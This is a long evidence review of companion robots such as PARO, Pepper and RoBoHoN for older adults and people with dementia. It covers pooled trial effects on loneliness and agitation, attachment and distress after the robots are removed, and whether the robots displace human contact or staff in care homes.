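A conventional random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary between settings but treats its estimate of that variation as exact, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow when there are few trials. Kim and Jeon used the Hartung-Knapp correction, which recalculates the uncertainty from the scatter of the results and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one (2.57 for six trials, 3.18 for four and 4.30 for three). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also corrected for small samples, but such corrections matter less with 19 studies.

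The effect of the correction is easiest to see for agitation. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations across four trials (0.17 to 0.56). Kim and Jeon also pooled four trials, including two of the same ones, and found a similar reduction of 0.32, but with a wider interval, from −0.07 to 0.71. With a multiplier of 1.96, their interval would have run from about 0.08 to 0.56, and the result would have been significant.

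For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the pooled analyses also differ on the size of the effect. Kim and Jeon found an average benefit of 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84), their only significant result, while Fan and colleagues found 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35). The choice of trials and scales probably explains much of the gap. Kim and Jeon counted agitation scores from Moyle's and Jøranson's trials, and anxiety scores from a trial by Petersen, as measures of neuropsychiatric symptoms. Fan and colleagues left those three trials out of this average.

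Kim and Jeon's result was also fragile, losing significance in five of six cases when they removed one trial at a time. The table and abstract for Petersen's trial appeared to show symptoms rising with PARO, but the conclusion described a decrease. Kim and Jeon assumed that the numbers represented improvement. Without that trial, the average was 0.40 and the interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.91).

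### What to expect in a new care home

Even with a reliable estimate of the average effect, a care-home manager would not know what to expect. The confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.84 describes uncertainty about the average across settings. A prediction interval gives the likely range of the true effect in a single new setting. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, it ran from −0.42 to 1.30, or from moderate harm to a very large benefit.

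The prediction interval combines the variance between trials, 0.088, with the standard error of the average, about 0.158. It is 0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.158²), or −0.42 to 1.30. More trials would reduce the standard error and narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval could remain wide because care homes would still differ. If the model is right, a robot would bring no benefit, or do some harm, in about one new setting in eight. However, the variance between settings is poorly known because there are only six trials.

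All seven of Kim and Jeon's prediction intervals included zero. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash did not report a prediction interval, but applying the same formula to their overall variance of 0.236 and standard error of 0.153 gives a range from a fall in loneliness of 1.7 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.5. Their average effect looks much more certain than Kim and Jeon's, but neither result guarantees that residents of a particular home will benefit.

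### Pet-like and talking devices

*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 randomized trials of digital treatments for loneliness and isolation. Robotic pets reduced loneliness by 1.17 standard deviations (0.11 to 2.24), while talking machines reduced it by only 0.08 (−0.48 to 0.64). Each average came from just two trials, so the difference is weak evidence that touch helps more than conversation.

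The two pet trials were the Turkish study of dialysis patients and a Taiwanese study in which people with mild dementia had group sessions with PARO that included discussion. One talking-machine trial tested Pepper with 24 care-home residents for two weeks. The other tested Fido, a Polish therapy chatbot with no robot body, with 68 people whose average age was 26.6. Fido's comparison group received a self-help book, whereas the pet trials compared robots with usual care. The difference between 1.17 and 0.08 could therefore come from the users' age, the comparison group or the group discussions. This difference is also statistically uncertain, with an approximate interval from −0.1 to 2.3.

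Larger comparisons do not show a clear advantage for pet robots. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pet robots, humanoids and voice assistants, although their intervals were wide enough to include a substantial difference. Fan and colleagues found no clear difference between animal-like and humanoid robots in their effect on depression, which agrees with Valentí Soler's direct comparison of PARO and NAO.

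*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) makes talking machines look more effective. Across ten studies of older people without cognitive impairment, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52), with a drop of 0.48 for talking robots and 0.27 for voice assistants, chatbots and screen characters. These figures compare loneliness before and after people used the machines, because too few studies had usable comparison groups. Hansen and colleagues instead measured how much more people improved with a machine than without one. Both results could be right if people in the comparison groups also improved.

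Satake and colleagues warn that some of the change may be regression to the mean, and none of their studies used blinded assessors. They left the one study that used a large language model out of their averages because it did not report the data they needed, so the averages describe an older generation of conversational systems.

### The average benefit

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) is the closest check on the loneliness result. It included only randomized trials and used the Hartung-Knapp correction. Three trials with 190 people gave an average reduction of 0.67, close to Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's figure, but the interval ran from −1.23 to 2.57. Gou and colleagues suggest that loneliness did not fall significantly because machines cannot offer real reciprocity. That may be so, but the interval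 also includes a very large benefit.

In the table, positive numbers mean less loneliness. The interval for Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's controlled studies has the missing minus sign restored.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, all studies | 19 | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, controlled | 8 | 0.88 | 0.04 to 1.71 |
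| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, uncontrolled | 11 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| Hansen and colleagues, randomized | 4 | 0.68 | −0.11 to 1.47 |
| Gou and colleagues, randomized | 3 | 0.67 | −1.23 to 2.57 |
| Satake and colleagues, before and after | 10 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |

All six averages favour the machines, but they are not independent because the reviews share trials. The trial of Pepper appears in all four reviews, and the Taiwanese PARO trial in three. In the two reviews limited to randomized trials, the intervals include zero. A modest short-term reduction in loneliness is plausible, especially compared with receiving nothing, but 0.59 is probably too high an estimate to plan around. The later Japanese trial by Murayama and Takase found a reduction of about 0.3 standard deviations, even with human operators behind the robot.

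For depression, Kim and Jeon found an average benefit of 0.20, as did Fan and colleagues, and both intervals included zero. Gou and colleagues found a significant benefit of 0.25, but it came mainly from programs that trained memory and thinking. Programs designed for companionship showed a benefit of only 0.07 (−0.33 to 0.47).

Dai, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *From Dogs to Robots*, reported a much larger benefit of 1.21 for robotic pets, but with an interval from −0.38 to 2.79. They used a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments indirectly through shared control groups. Their estimates were higher for live dogs, at 2.04, and for dogs combined with walking exercises, at 4.82. Effects of that size are so unusual for depression that they cast doubt on the underlying trials.

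The most consistent finding is that emotional response and social engagement improve around the robot. In *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo (2025) examined 16 earlier reviews, and every one that covered these outcomes reported an improvement. This fits Moyle's films, in which participants spent longer looking and talking. However, Romeo and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, and many of the reviews drew on the same trials. They rated all 16 reviews as low or critically low in quality.

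For people with moderate to severe dementia, Kim and Jeon consider the most promising option to be PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, led by trained staff two or three times a week for at least ten weeks. They recommend testing these sessions further before homes adopt them routinely. In most of the trials they pooled, researchers took the last measurements when the sessions ended, after 16 weeks or less, so the averages cannot show whether any benefit lasts.

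## Attachment over time and after the robot is removed

Some researchers have followed users for longer than most of the trials did, or returned after the robot was removed. Most of these studies were small and had no comparison group, so they are better at showing what can happen than how often it happens.

### Whether interest lasts

In 2007 Wada and Shibata reported on a care house where residents shared two PAROs. They interviewed residents, filmed the public areas, charted people's social ties and tested their urine for stress hormones. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) counts this among the deployments that lasted for months, but the results it describes come from the first month. Residents socialized more and their hormone profiles improved. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether PARO caused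 this or any new object would have had the same effect. The results also describe the residents as a group, so they don't show whether any individual grew attached to the robot.

A comparison of PARO with a toy lion ran for longer but involved very little contact. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* (Figliano, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) lists it as an 18-month study of 30 residents, with 15-minute sessions three to six months apart. Each resident could have had at most about seven sessions, or an hour and three-quarters in total. Such a study can compare immediate reactions to the two objects, but a bond has little chance to form when months pass between meetings, and a resident with dementia may not remember the last one. Long studies are also hard to interpret because the surroundings and the people change, as *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly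 People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014) mentions. Dementia usually gets worse, so a resident who responds less to PARO after a year may be bored with it or may be more ill.

A Japanese nursing home introduced Ifbot, a robot that sang and set trivia quizzes, in 2007. The home's director said that residents lost interest after about a month and preferred stuffed animals. This anecdote is second-hand and comes from an opinion piece in The Conversation that argues against robot carers. However, it is consistent with surveys of long-term research cited by Khan and Blagrove, which found that novelty accounts for much of people's early engagement with robots and that interest declines after a few weeks.

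*Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* (2020) describes a 2004 study of 13 people with dementia in a geriatric care facility. Their interest in AIBO increased over time, but they formed little attachment to it. A furry toy dog with simple puppy-like behaviours had similar effects, and the occupational therapist had to prompt people less to play with it. Interest can evidently grow without much attachment, so growing interest is poor evidence that people are becoming attached.

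In private homes, use may drop and then level off. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (2023) describes a trial in which people could talk to a robot whenever they wanted. Some felt confused or uncomfortable at first. By the end, participants spoke to it less than in the first week, but they were still using it and the decline seemed to have stopped.

Benefits can also last beyond the first few weeks. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (2021) cites a study in which older people without cognitive impairment were less lonely after a month with a robotic pet, and remained so after a second month. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, surveyed 19 people three times during six months with a Joy for All pet and found no decrease in loneliness or depression. But the participants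 had reported little of either at the start, so they had little room to improve.

The longest follow-up was of families with children. Khan and Blagrove report that 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years after a six-month study. In *The robot that stayed*, 12 of the 19 described strong affection for the retired robot or treated it as a person, and one child said it was like a brother. However, a family can keep a robot without using it, and a child in a family has much more company than a widow who lives alone.

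### Attachment to Pepper over eight sessions

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, measured attachment itself. They analysed results from 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, who each met the humanoid robot Pepper eight times in four weeks. For five to eight minutes Pepper told them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world, asked simple questions and gave scripted replies. An experimenter who sat out of sight triggered each line. Each person therefore spent about an hour with the robot at most.

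Van Maris and colleagues measured attachment with nine statements adapted from a scale for attachment to consumer products. Participants answered on a five-point scale after the fourth session, after the eighth, and at a final meeting without the robot. The researchers had expected attachment to grow, but the average did not change significantly. Five people scored low, seven medium and two high. The two high scorers averaged 4.06 and stayed high throughout. They also trusted the robot more than the low scorers did, and the researchers thought these two might come to rely on it too much.

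Two of the 14 participants, or 14%, were highly attached, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The questionnaire was also given too late to detect any rise in attachment during the first two weeks. Both highly attached people had met a version of Pepper that displayed emotions through its voice and gestures. This is only weak evidence that displayed emotion encourages attachment, because ten of the 14 participants had met that version, so both would have come from that group about half the time by chance.

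Four people said they would miss Pepper, and two of them had scored low on attachment. The researchers suggest that these two would miss the novelty and the social occasion more than the robot. If so, asking people whether they will miss a robot does not reliably show who is attached to it.

Van Maris and colleagues inferred from the modest scores that older people might not become distressed if the robot broke or was taken away. They did not test this, because they did not follow participants after the final meeting. They also gave each participant a photograph of himself or herself with Pepper and a way to get in touch to see the robot again. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, so they had less to lose than many users of companion robots.

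### Thirteen people who lost RoBoHoN

*Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) gives the fullest account of removal. Yamazaki and colleagues lent RoBoHoN, a small talking robot, to 13 people in the suburbs north of Osaka. Eleven were women, and the average age was 83. Twelve lived alone in their own homes and one lived in a nursing home. Most saw relatives about once a month, and two had no relatives. Participants kept the robot for 32 to 134 days and could use it at any hour, so they had far more opportunity to bond with it than anyone in the trials with scheduled sessions.

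Participants answered a 30-item questionnaire about close relationships on the day the robot left and again two months later. They completed one version about other people and another about robots, rating each item from 1 to 7. The questionnaire measures anxiety, meaning worry that the other will be unavailable or abandon them, and avoidance, meaning discomfort with being close to the other or depending on them. Participants also rated some simple statements from 1 to 5.

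| Average score | Day of removal | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about people (1–7) | 2.22 | 2.49 |
| Anxiety about the robot (1–7) | 2.30 | 2.82 |
| Avoidance of people (1–7) | 4.29 | 4.26 |
| Avoidance of the robot (1–7) | 2.96 | 2.53 |
| "I feel close to RoBoHoN" (1–5) | 4.69 | 4.62 |
| "I feel lonely" (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.77 |

Of these scores, only loneliness changed significantly over the two months (p = 0.009). At both measurements, participants were significantly less avoidant of the robot than of people. One woman explained that she could tell RoBoHoN anything because it would not repeat what she said.

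Yamazaki and colleagues concluded that attachment to the robot lasted for two months after it had gone. The ratings of closeness support this better than the questionnaire does. The questionnaire measures anxiety and avoidance, which describe how secure a person feels in a relationship, not how strong the bond is, so someone who cared nothing for the robot could score low on both. The lack of a significant change is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because a study of 13 people can detect only large differences.

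In interviews two months after removal, the researchers asked how long participants had felt lonely because the robot was gone. Nine said between a day and a week. They said they got used to its absence as housework, an eye problem or visits to a day centre took up their attention. One woman said she had not felt lonely, but her daughter thought she had been lonely on the first day and had then forgotten the robot.

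The other three took a month or longer. One, an 86-year-old woman, had kept RoBoHoN for 134 days, longer than anyone else. She said the first three days to a week had been especially hard, she still thought of the robot about seven times a day, and she hoped it would come back. A neighbour lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal as a substitute, and her daughter considered buying a RoBoHoN. Another, aged 89, felt lonely for about a month. She said that separation was inevitable and that she wanted a series of new encounters.

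The three people who recovered slowly were all among the five who had kept the robot for at least 120 days. Of the other two, one recovered in a day and the other in a week. Longer use may make the loss harder, but the 120-day cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, and a pattern in 13 people could easily be due to chance.

All 13 said they were glad to have had the robot, but the question was leading. Interviewers asked whether they felt "fortunate" to have kept company with it, and people may be reluctant to disappoint researchers who lent them something. One woman may have been relieved when the robot was removed, because she had accidentally set RoBoHoN's morning alarm and worried about when it would next start talking.

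The third person who recovered slowly was the 83-year-old nursing-home resident whose screaming and yelling increased after the robot left. She had no relatives, and two months later she was still lonely. Her caregiver said that staff had not noticed how much talking to RoBoHoN calmed her until it was gone. A staff member had once asked her to promise not to yell while the robot was there, and she had kept quiet all day. After the robot was removed, such requests no longer worked.

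The caregiver said that while RoBoHoN was there, it encouraged the resident to talk to staff and other residents, but that the resident also became more aggressive towards some of them, as though the robot were cheering her on. When staff asked the resident a question, the robot sometimes replied "I'm fine" before she could, and they took this as the robot protecting her from them. The caregiver advised against bringing RoBoHoN back only to remove it again, because she doubted that the resident would get used to losing it and feared that a second loss might make her worse.

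### A return to the old level or something worse

The rise in loneliness from 1.77 to 2.77 may mean that taking the robot away harmed people, but we can't tell without knowing how lonely they were before it came. Yamazaki and colleagues could not measure this for everyone.

The two averages that the researchers collected fit three possibilities equally well, depending on the average loneliness score before the robot arrived. If that score was about 2.8, the robot reduced loneliness by a point, and removing it put people back where they started. If it was 1.8, the robot did not reduce their loneliness, and losing it left them worse off than if they had never had it. If it was 3.5, they still had some of the benefit two months after the robot was removed.

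The interviews suggest that loneliness returned to its old level. Nine people said they had stopped missing the robot within a week, yet average loneliness two months later was one point higher than on the day it left. The three people who recovered slowly cannot account for the whole rise, because the 13 people's ratings rose by 13 points in total and three people could have added at most 12, even if each had gone from the lowest rating to the highest. So at least one person who had recovered quickly from the loss, or had not felt it at all, was lonelier than on the day of removal. The simplest explanation is that such people no longer missed RoBoHoN itself but were again spending most of the day alone. This is only an inference, and it depends on what people with some cognitive decline remembered about the previous two months.

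Part of the rise in self-rated loneliness may not be real. Relatives and staff rated participants' loneliness at 2.53 on the day the robot was removed and 2.80 two months later, which is not a significant change. Participants rated their own loneliness at only 1.77 on the day of removal. Relatives may have failed to see how much the robot was helping, or participants may have understated their loneliness in front of the researchers who had come to collect the robot. The study also had no comparison group, so illness, a change of season or ordinary decline could have made people lonelier over those two months.

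The way people left the study probably made removal look easier than it was. Of the 18 participants, two withdrew and three bought their own RoBoHoN when the researchers came for the borrowed one. The analysis excluded the three buyers because they never had to live without the robot, but they may have been among the most attached. If all three would have taken a month or more to recover, six of 16 people would have recovered slowly instead of three of 13. Buying the robot does not show that they were dependent on it, though, since people also buy things they enjoy and can afford.

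Moyle's trial found no rebound in mood five weeks after the last session with PARO, but her participants had never had the robot to themselves all day. The nursing-home resident is the most worrying case, but hers also lacks a baseline. She already screamed daily before RoBoHoN arrived, and nobody had counted the episodes, so we do not know whether she was worse after it was removed than before it came, or only worse than while she had it.

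### Telepresence robots in Canadian care homes

*Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of withdrawal, though its robots were not companions in themselves. It combined a project in Canada with one in the United States, but only the Canadian project took robots away from people who had been living with them. In the American project, researchers showed 33 people a robot that carries objects around the home, then asked them how they might use it. One person repeatedly asked to have it for longer, which shows interest in the robot but does not show how people respond to losing it.

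The Canadian team placed 20 telepresence robots in five care homes between 2021 and 2024. Relatives could start a video call from their own device and steer the robot around the building, without the resident having to do anything. The team interviewed 18 residents with dementia, 17 relatives and 20 staff and managers. After the robots had gone, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left," adding that they had liked seeing people through him. Another resident had also enjoyed his family's calls but did not mind losing the robot, because he was used to the telephone beside his bed.

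These residents had lost a way of seeing their families as well as a robot, so their reactions can't be attributed to attachment to the robot alone. The contrast between them is still useful, because the man with the telephone could get most of what the robot had given him in another way. Some of RoBoHoN's users also said that alternatives, such as a day centre or visits from helpers, made its absence easier. How much people suffer after a removal may therefore depend as much on what else they have as on how attached they were. Hung and colleagues report individual accounts and did not measure how many residents grieved or for how long.

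The study also shows that homes can stop using robots for reasons unrelated to the resident. Staff had to keep the robots charged and in position, and some homes worried about this extra work when deciding whether to continue using them after the project ended.

### What counts as a bond

Researchers differ as much in how they measure attachment as in how they use the word. Khan and Blagrove cite a 2025 review by Mitchell and Jeon of 30 studies of attachment to robots. All 30 relied on people's own reports, and some borrowed questionnaires on romantic love, rapport in customer service or attitudes to products. Sixteen lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or more.

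Khan and Blagrove propose replacing these scales with four questions about a particular person and a particular robot:

1. Is there a tie at all? The relationship must outlast the first few weeks, matter to the person and lead them to seek contact voluntarily. The person must also show distress when an actual separation occurs.
2. Is it selective? The person must prefer this robot to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit that differs only in having no shared history with them.
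3. Does the robot regulate the person's body or emotions? It might, for example, reduce their stress hormones or steady their heart rate.
4. Does it provide security? The person must turn to this robot when frightened or distressed, or explore more confidently when it is available.

A tie that meets the first, second and fourth conditions is an attachment in the strict sense used in developmental psychology, which is modeled on an infant's relationship with a parent. A tie that meets the first three is an "affective social bond". Weaker categories include "affectional tie", when there is evidence for only the first condition, and "non-specific regulation", when there is evidence for only the third.

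These standards are much stricter than the everyday meaning of attachment, which is a felt bond. When Khan and Blagrove applied them to published studies, they found none that established both selectivity and regulation for the same pair. They class Wada and Shibata's study as non-specific regulation, because nobody tested whether residents needed those two PAROs or would have responded to any new robot. Another study found that the stress hormone cortisol fell in robot owners and non-owners alike, so contact with a robot can evidently calm people who have no bond with it.

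The best evidence of selective attachment comes from owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. After Sony withdrew support for its older models in 2014, some owners paid independent repairers to keep their own robot running even though they could have replaced it, which suggests that the particular robot mattered to them.

Yamazaki's study would probably support the label "affectional tie" for most participants, who had the robot for at least a month, valued it and felt lonely when it was removed. The study could not support a stronger label, because nobody offered participants a second RoBoHoN or measured their bodily responses. The eight short meetings with Pepper would not be evidence of even the weakest kind of tie, since van Maris and colleagues recorded no distress at an actual separation.

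The procedure makes it clearer what a study has shown, but it has limitations. Someone deeply fond of a robot that never breaks down cannot pass the first test, because they have never been without it. Khan and Blagrove oppose deliberately separating care-home residents from robots for research, so evidence about the most vulnerable users would have to come from breakdowns and other interruptions that happen anyway. The criteria come from research on infants, voles, monkeys and dogs, and Khan and Blagrove accept that researchers still have to test whether they apply to people and robots.

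### Telling attachment from dependency

Distress at separation counts as a normal part of any bond under the first question in the procedure, so it cannot show dependency by itself.

Khan and Blagrove argue that reliance could go beyond fondness because the body may adjust to the regular presence of a partner who helps keep it calm. When that partner goes, the body has to resume work it had stopped doing for itself. If they are right, a person who loses a robot should be worse off than before it arrived, at least for a time. The effect might appear only when something upsetting happens and the robot is not there to help. It might also show up in sleep or resting heart rate, which people can't easily report on a questionnaire. Nobody has yet demonstrated this in users of companion robots.

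Khan and Blagrove also say that such reliance can be benign, and that the right response is to keep the robot available. Reliance becomes dependency only when it is also harmful and hard to reduce, and much of the evidence for that has to come from before the robot is removed.

| What researchers could record | Fits attachment alone | Points towards dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to use the robot less | The person manages it, perhaps with regret | The person wants to cut down and repeatedly fails |
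| Meals, sleep, visitors and activities while the robot is there | Much as before, or better | The person gives some of them up to be with the robot |
| Reaction to a short breakdown | Disappointment that passes or that other company relieves | Severe distress that nothing else relieves |
| Mood and behaviour months after removal | At least as good as before the robot came | Still worse than before the robot came |

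None of these signs is conclusive. A person in failing health may give up activities for reasons unrelated to the robot, and long grief can leave someone worse off who was never dependent on it. Researchers would need a baseline, a comparison group and daily ratings during the first two weeks after removal, when most of Yamazaki's participants said they had felt the loss. If some users could keep their robots when the study ended, researchers could compare them with those who gave theirs back. Researchers should plan how the study will end before it starts, so that nobody loses a valued companion merely because the funding has run out.

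By these criteria, the 86-year-old who thought of RoBoHoN seven times a day was strongly attached, and she found its absence hard. But she kept going to her day centre, and neither she nor her daughter described anything she had given up because of the robot. The nursing-home resident comes closer to dependency, because she was still distressed after two months and had become more aggressive while she had the robot. But it had also encouraged her to talk to other people and to get up on time, and she still got up on time after it was removed.

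The missing baseline matters for her care. If she was screaming more than she had before RoBoHoN came, her caregiver had good reason to fear another cycle of attachment and loss. If she had only gone back to screaming as much as she used to, the robot had been an effective treatment and the home should have tried to get it back permanently. Counting the episodes for a few weeks before the robot arrived would have helped the staff decide.

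## Whether robots replace or increase human contact

RoBoHoN encouraged the nursing-home resident in Yamazaki's study to talk to staff and other residents. This is evidence against social withdrawal, but the robot could still have displaced human contact if her carers looked in less often. A robot can even reduce withdrawal while increasing displacement, for example if residents chat more around it in the lounge while their families visit less.

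### Conversation around a shared robot

The longest study of residents' ties to each other comes from the Japanese care house with two shared PAROs, which were switched on for more than nine hours a day. *Living With Seal Robots* (Wada and Shibata, 2007) covered the first month, and *Social Effects of Robot Therapy in a Care House* (Wada and Shibata, 2009) covered a full year. Wada and Shibata used a "free pile sort", in which each resident sorts the others into groups who seem to belong together. Comparing these groupings shows who is close to whom and how that changes. They concluded that the robots had encouraged residents to talk to each other and strengthened their ties.

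The robots were available all day, which makes this study closer to ordinary use than a trial with scheduled sessions. But it had no comparison group, and people who share a house for a year often grow closer anyway. One of the two researchers had invented the robot. The pile sort covered only ties between residents, so it could not show whether staff or relatives spent more or less time with the residents.

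In Robinson's New Zealand trial, which reported the large fall in loneliness, 40 residents either joined group sessions with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks or continued with the home's usual activities, sometimes with a live dog present. Abbott and colleagues report that more residents joined in conversation during the PARO sessions than during the dog sessions or the usual activities. However, the usual activities included films and bingo, which give residents little chance to talk. The people leading the PARO sessions also encouraged residents to pass the robot round and had topics ready in case conversation stopped.

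PARO probably encourages conversation because it gives people something to talk about. When it moves or cries, everyone at the table notices, and anyone can comment. Commenting is easier for a person with dementia than recalling what she did yesterday. In an Italian nursing home, a therapist put PARO on a table and left five residents alone with it for 20 minutes. One woman told the seal that she would take it out on a lead when it grew up, but she could not think of the word for lead and mimed it. Another woman supplied the word, and the first went on talking to the group about how much PARO understood.

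The same thing can happen with staff and visitors. Abbott and colleagues found reports that staff joked with residents about the robot and that relatives were glad to have something new to discuss. One therapist described a resident who could no longer speak but touched her husband's hand while they both stroked PARO.

A shared object can also distract people from each other. In *Mood and behavioural effects of social robots in conversation situations*, Okabe, Sakane and colleagues (2025) asked ten pairs, each a resident and a staff member, to talk for 20 minutes with Sony's robot dog aibo present and for 20 minutes without it. Both residents and staff were in a better mood after talking with aibo there. Residents spoke for about as long either way, but staff spoke less when the dog was present, and the conversation was shallower. Perhaps staff no longer had to work so hard to keep the conversation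 going. With only ten pairs, the result is preliminary, but it shows that people can enjoy a conversation more while saying less to each other.

Many measures in this research also mix talking to a robot with talking to a person. In Thodberg's Danish trial, for example, observers recorded what residents said both to the visiting animal and to the person who brought it. A resident who spends ten minutes chatting to a robot seal has talked more, but may not have had any more human company. In an American home where researchers left PARO on a table in the common areas, one resident told it, "My son left me here, I want to go home but I can't." A carer would want to know this, but whether one found out depended on who else was sitting nearby.

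### What the group and the facilitator contribute

A robot can only give people a shared topic if other people are around. In Moyle's large Australian trial, residents used the PARO seal and the switched-off toy about equally to engage with other people, possibly because each resident had the seal to themselves.

Residents may talk to each other around a robot even when no one leads the group. The Italian residents did so after the therapist had stepped back. In the American home, researchers brought PARO in for 35 one-hour sessions, two or three times a week, and gave no guidance on how to use it. Residents talked about the robot as well as to it, and nurses began borrowing it to comfort anxious people. Both studies were observational and had no comparison group, so they show that conversation can start without a leader but not how much of it was due to the robot.

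A facilitator matters more for people whom the group would otherwise leave out. At the Canadian home where staff invited only English speakers to PARO sessions, Hung and colleagues met Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker who used to sit alone in the common area and smile as she watched the others. She joined in only when a researcher invited her over. She then hugged and kissed the seal, and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family.

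### Residents who refuse the robot or prefer it to people

Some residents do not want to interact with a robot. In one study covered by Hung and colleagues' 2019 review of PARO research, one person in ten refused to interact with the robot. The other studies did not report a refusal rate. Residents in the studies reviewed by Abbott and colleagues complained that PARO was too heavy or too mechanical, and some were bored. One became aggressive when someone handed her PARO. Others seemed embarrassed to hold a toy-like object in front of other people, which is harder to avoid in a group. If a home builds its social activities around a robot, these residents may have less company than before.

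Actual signs of withdrawal are rarer. Abbott and colleagues cite two studies in which residents became so attached to a robotic pet that it harmed their relationships with other residents. One study interviewed 11 carers in a Swedish dementia home, and the other used films of five people from Moyle's trial. Residents also had trouble sharing PARO, because homes could seldom afford more than one. A resident who refuses to share the seal may quarrel with other residents without losing interest in them, so such conflict is not always a sign of withdrawal.

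The 2019 review by Hung and colleagues also notes that residents with greater cognitive impairment tended to interact with PARO and not with other people. The robot may have drawn them away from people. Or it may have been one of the few companions they could still manage, since people with advanced dementia often find conversation difficult and PARO does not need an answer. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much these residents had interacted with people before PARO arrived.

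The best evidence from private homes is a four-week trial in which Murayama and Takase found no measurable change in how often participants had contact with other people. The trial was too short to rule out a gradual decline in contact.

Much of the fear that robots will make older people withdraw from others comes from carers imagining what might happen. For *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. Some carers feared that older people would go out less because the robot was company enough. One worried about "a relationship at the push of a button that you can turn off." Interviewees had watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper but did not need experience of using one. Their comments are useful for deciding what to measure, but they are not evidence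 that robots isolate people.

Overall, the studies give little sign that companion robots commonly cause withdrawal in care homes, at least when people use them together. There is much less evidence about how a robot affects someone who uses it alone in her room for months.

### Extra work in a Japanese care home

James Wright spent seven months studying a publicly funded Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a significant physical disability. Wright watched how staff cared for them before any robots arrived, during trials of three robots, and after the robots had left. They were Hug, which lifts people; PARO; and Pepper, which helped with recreation.

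Wright expected to see how well robots saved labour, but at Sakura they created more of it. Staff had to clean, store, update and move them. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely that these manual tasks tended to crowd out the skilled part of care, which involves talking to residents and building relationships with them. Staff often said they wanted to be physically close to residents, but Wright found that the robots increased the distance between them. He concludes that the robots "displaced rather than replaced" human labour, meaning that staff moved from one kind of work to another. Residents could therefore lose some of the staff's attention even though nobody had lost a job.

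The reaction to Hug, a lifting machine, shows how much staff valued this contact. The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, even though more than 80% of them reported back pain. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents around like luggage. They were happy to use tablet computers for their notes, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, but these devices didn't come between a carer and a resident.

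Anne Allison writes in her review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* that the objections came from staff, while some residents did not mind the robots or welcomed them, particularly PARO. Hundt (2024) argues in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics* that Wright's descriptions of residents suggest PARO may have worked better than he and the staff indicated. This is a fair criticism, because a robot that is a nuisance for staff can still be good for the person holding it. But the director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough time, and Sakura did not adopt them.

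Wright's account covers a single home and trials of only six weeks each, when staff were still getting used to the robots, so some of the extra work might have shrunk with practice. But he also interviewed managers and staff at several Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and found that staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months, which left the robots little chance to replace human contact. In another case Wright cites, residents with advanced dementia got more attention from staff, who reorganized their routines to observe them more carefully after seeing their reactions to PARO.

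### Staffing in 857 Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether robots lead nursing homes in general to employ fewer people, which an ethnography of one home cannot show. It uses the 2017 survey and the regional subsidies described earlier. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about US$1,000). For each prefecture, the researchers divided the number of robots it planned to subsidize by the number of nursing homes there. They used this figure to predict which homes would have robots.

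One extra planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had adopted any robot by about 43 percentage points. The average plan was for 0.21 robots per home, so it raised adoption by about 9 points compared with no plan. The published estimates imply that homes under an average plan had roughly 2.5% more care workers than similar homes without one. If the robots caused that whole difference, and only 9 homes in 100 had adopted one because of the subsidy, adoption must have increased the number of care workers in those homes by about 28%. The corresponding figure for nurses was 39%.

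Eggleston and colleagues found no sign that robots reduced the number of staff in nursing homes. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Stanford APARC describes the robot subsidies as a "geographic nudge" that let the researchers confidently isolate the robots' effect.

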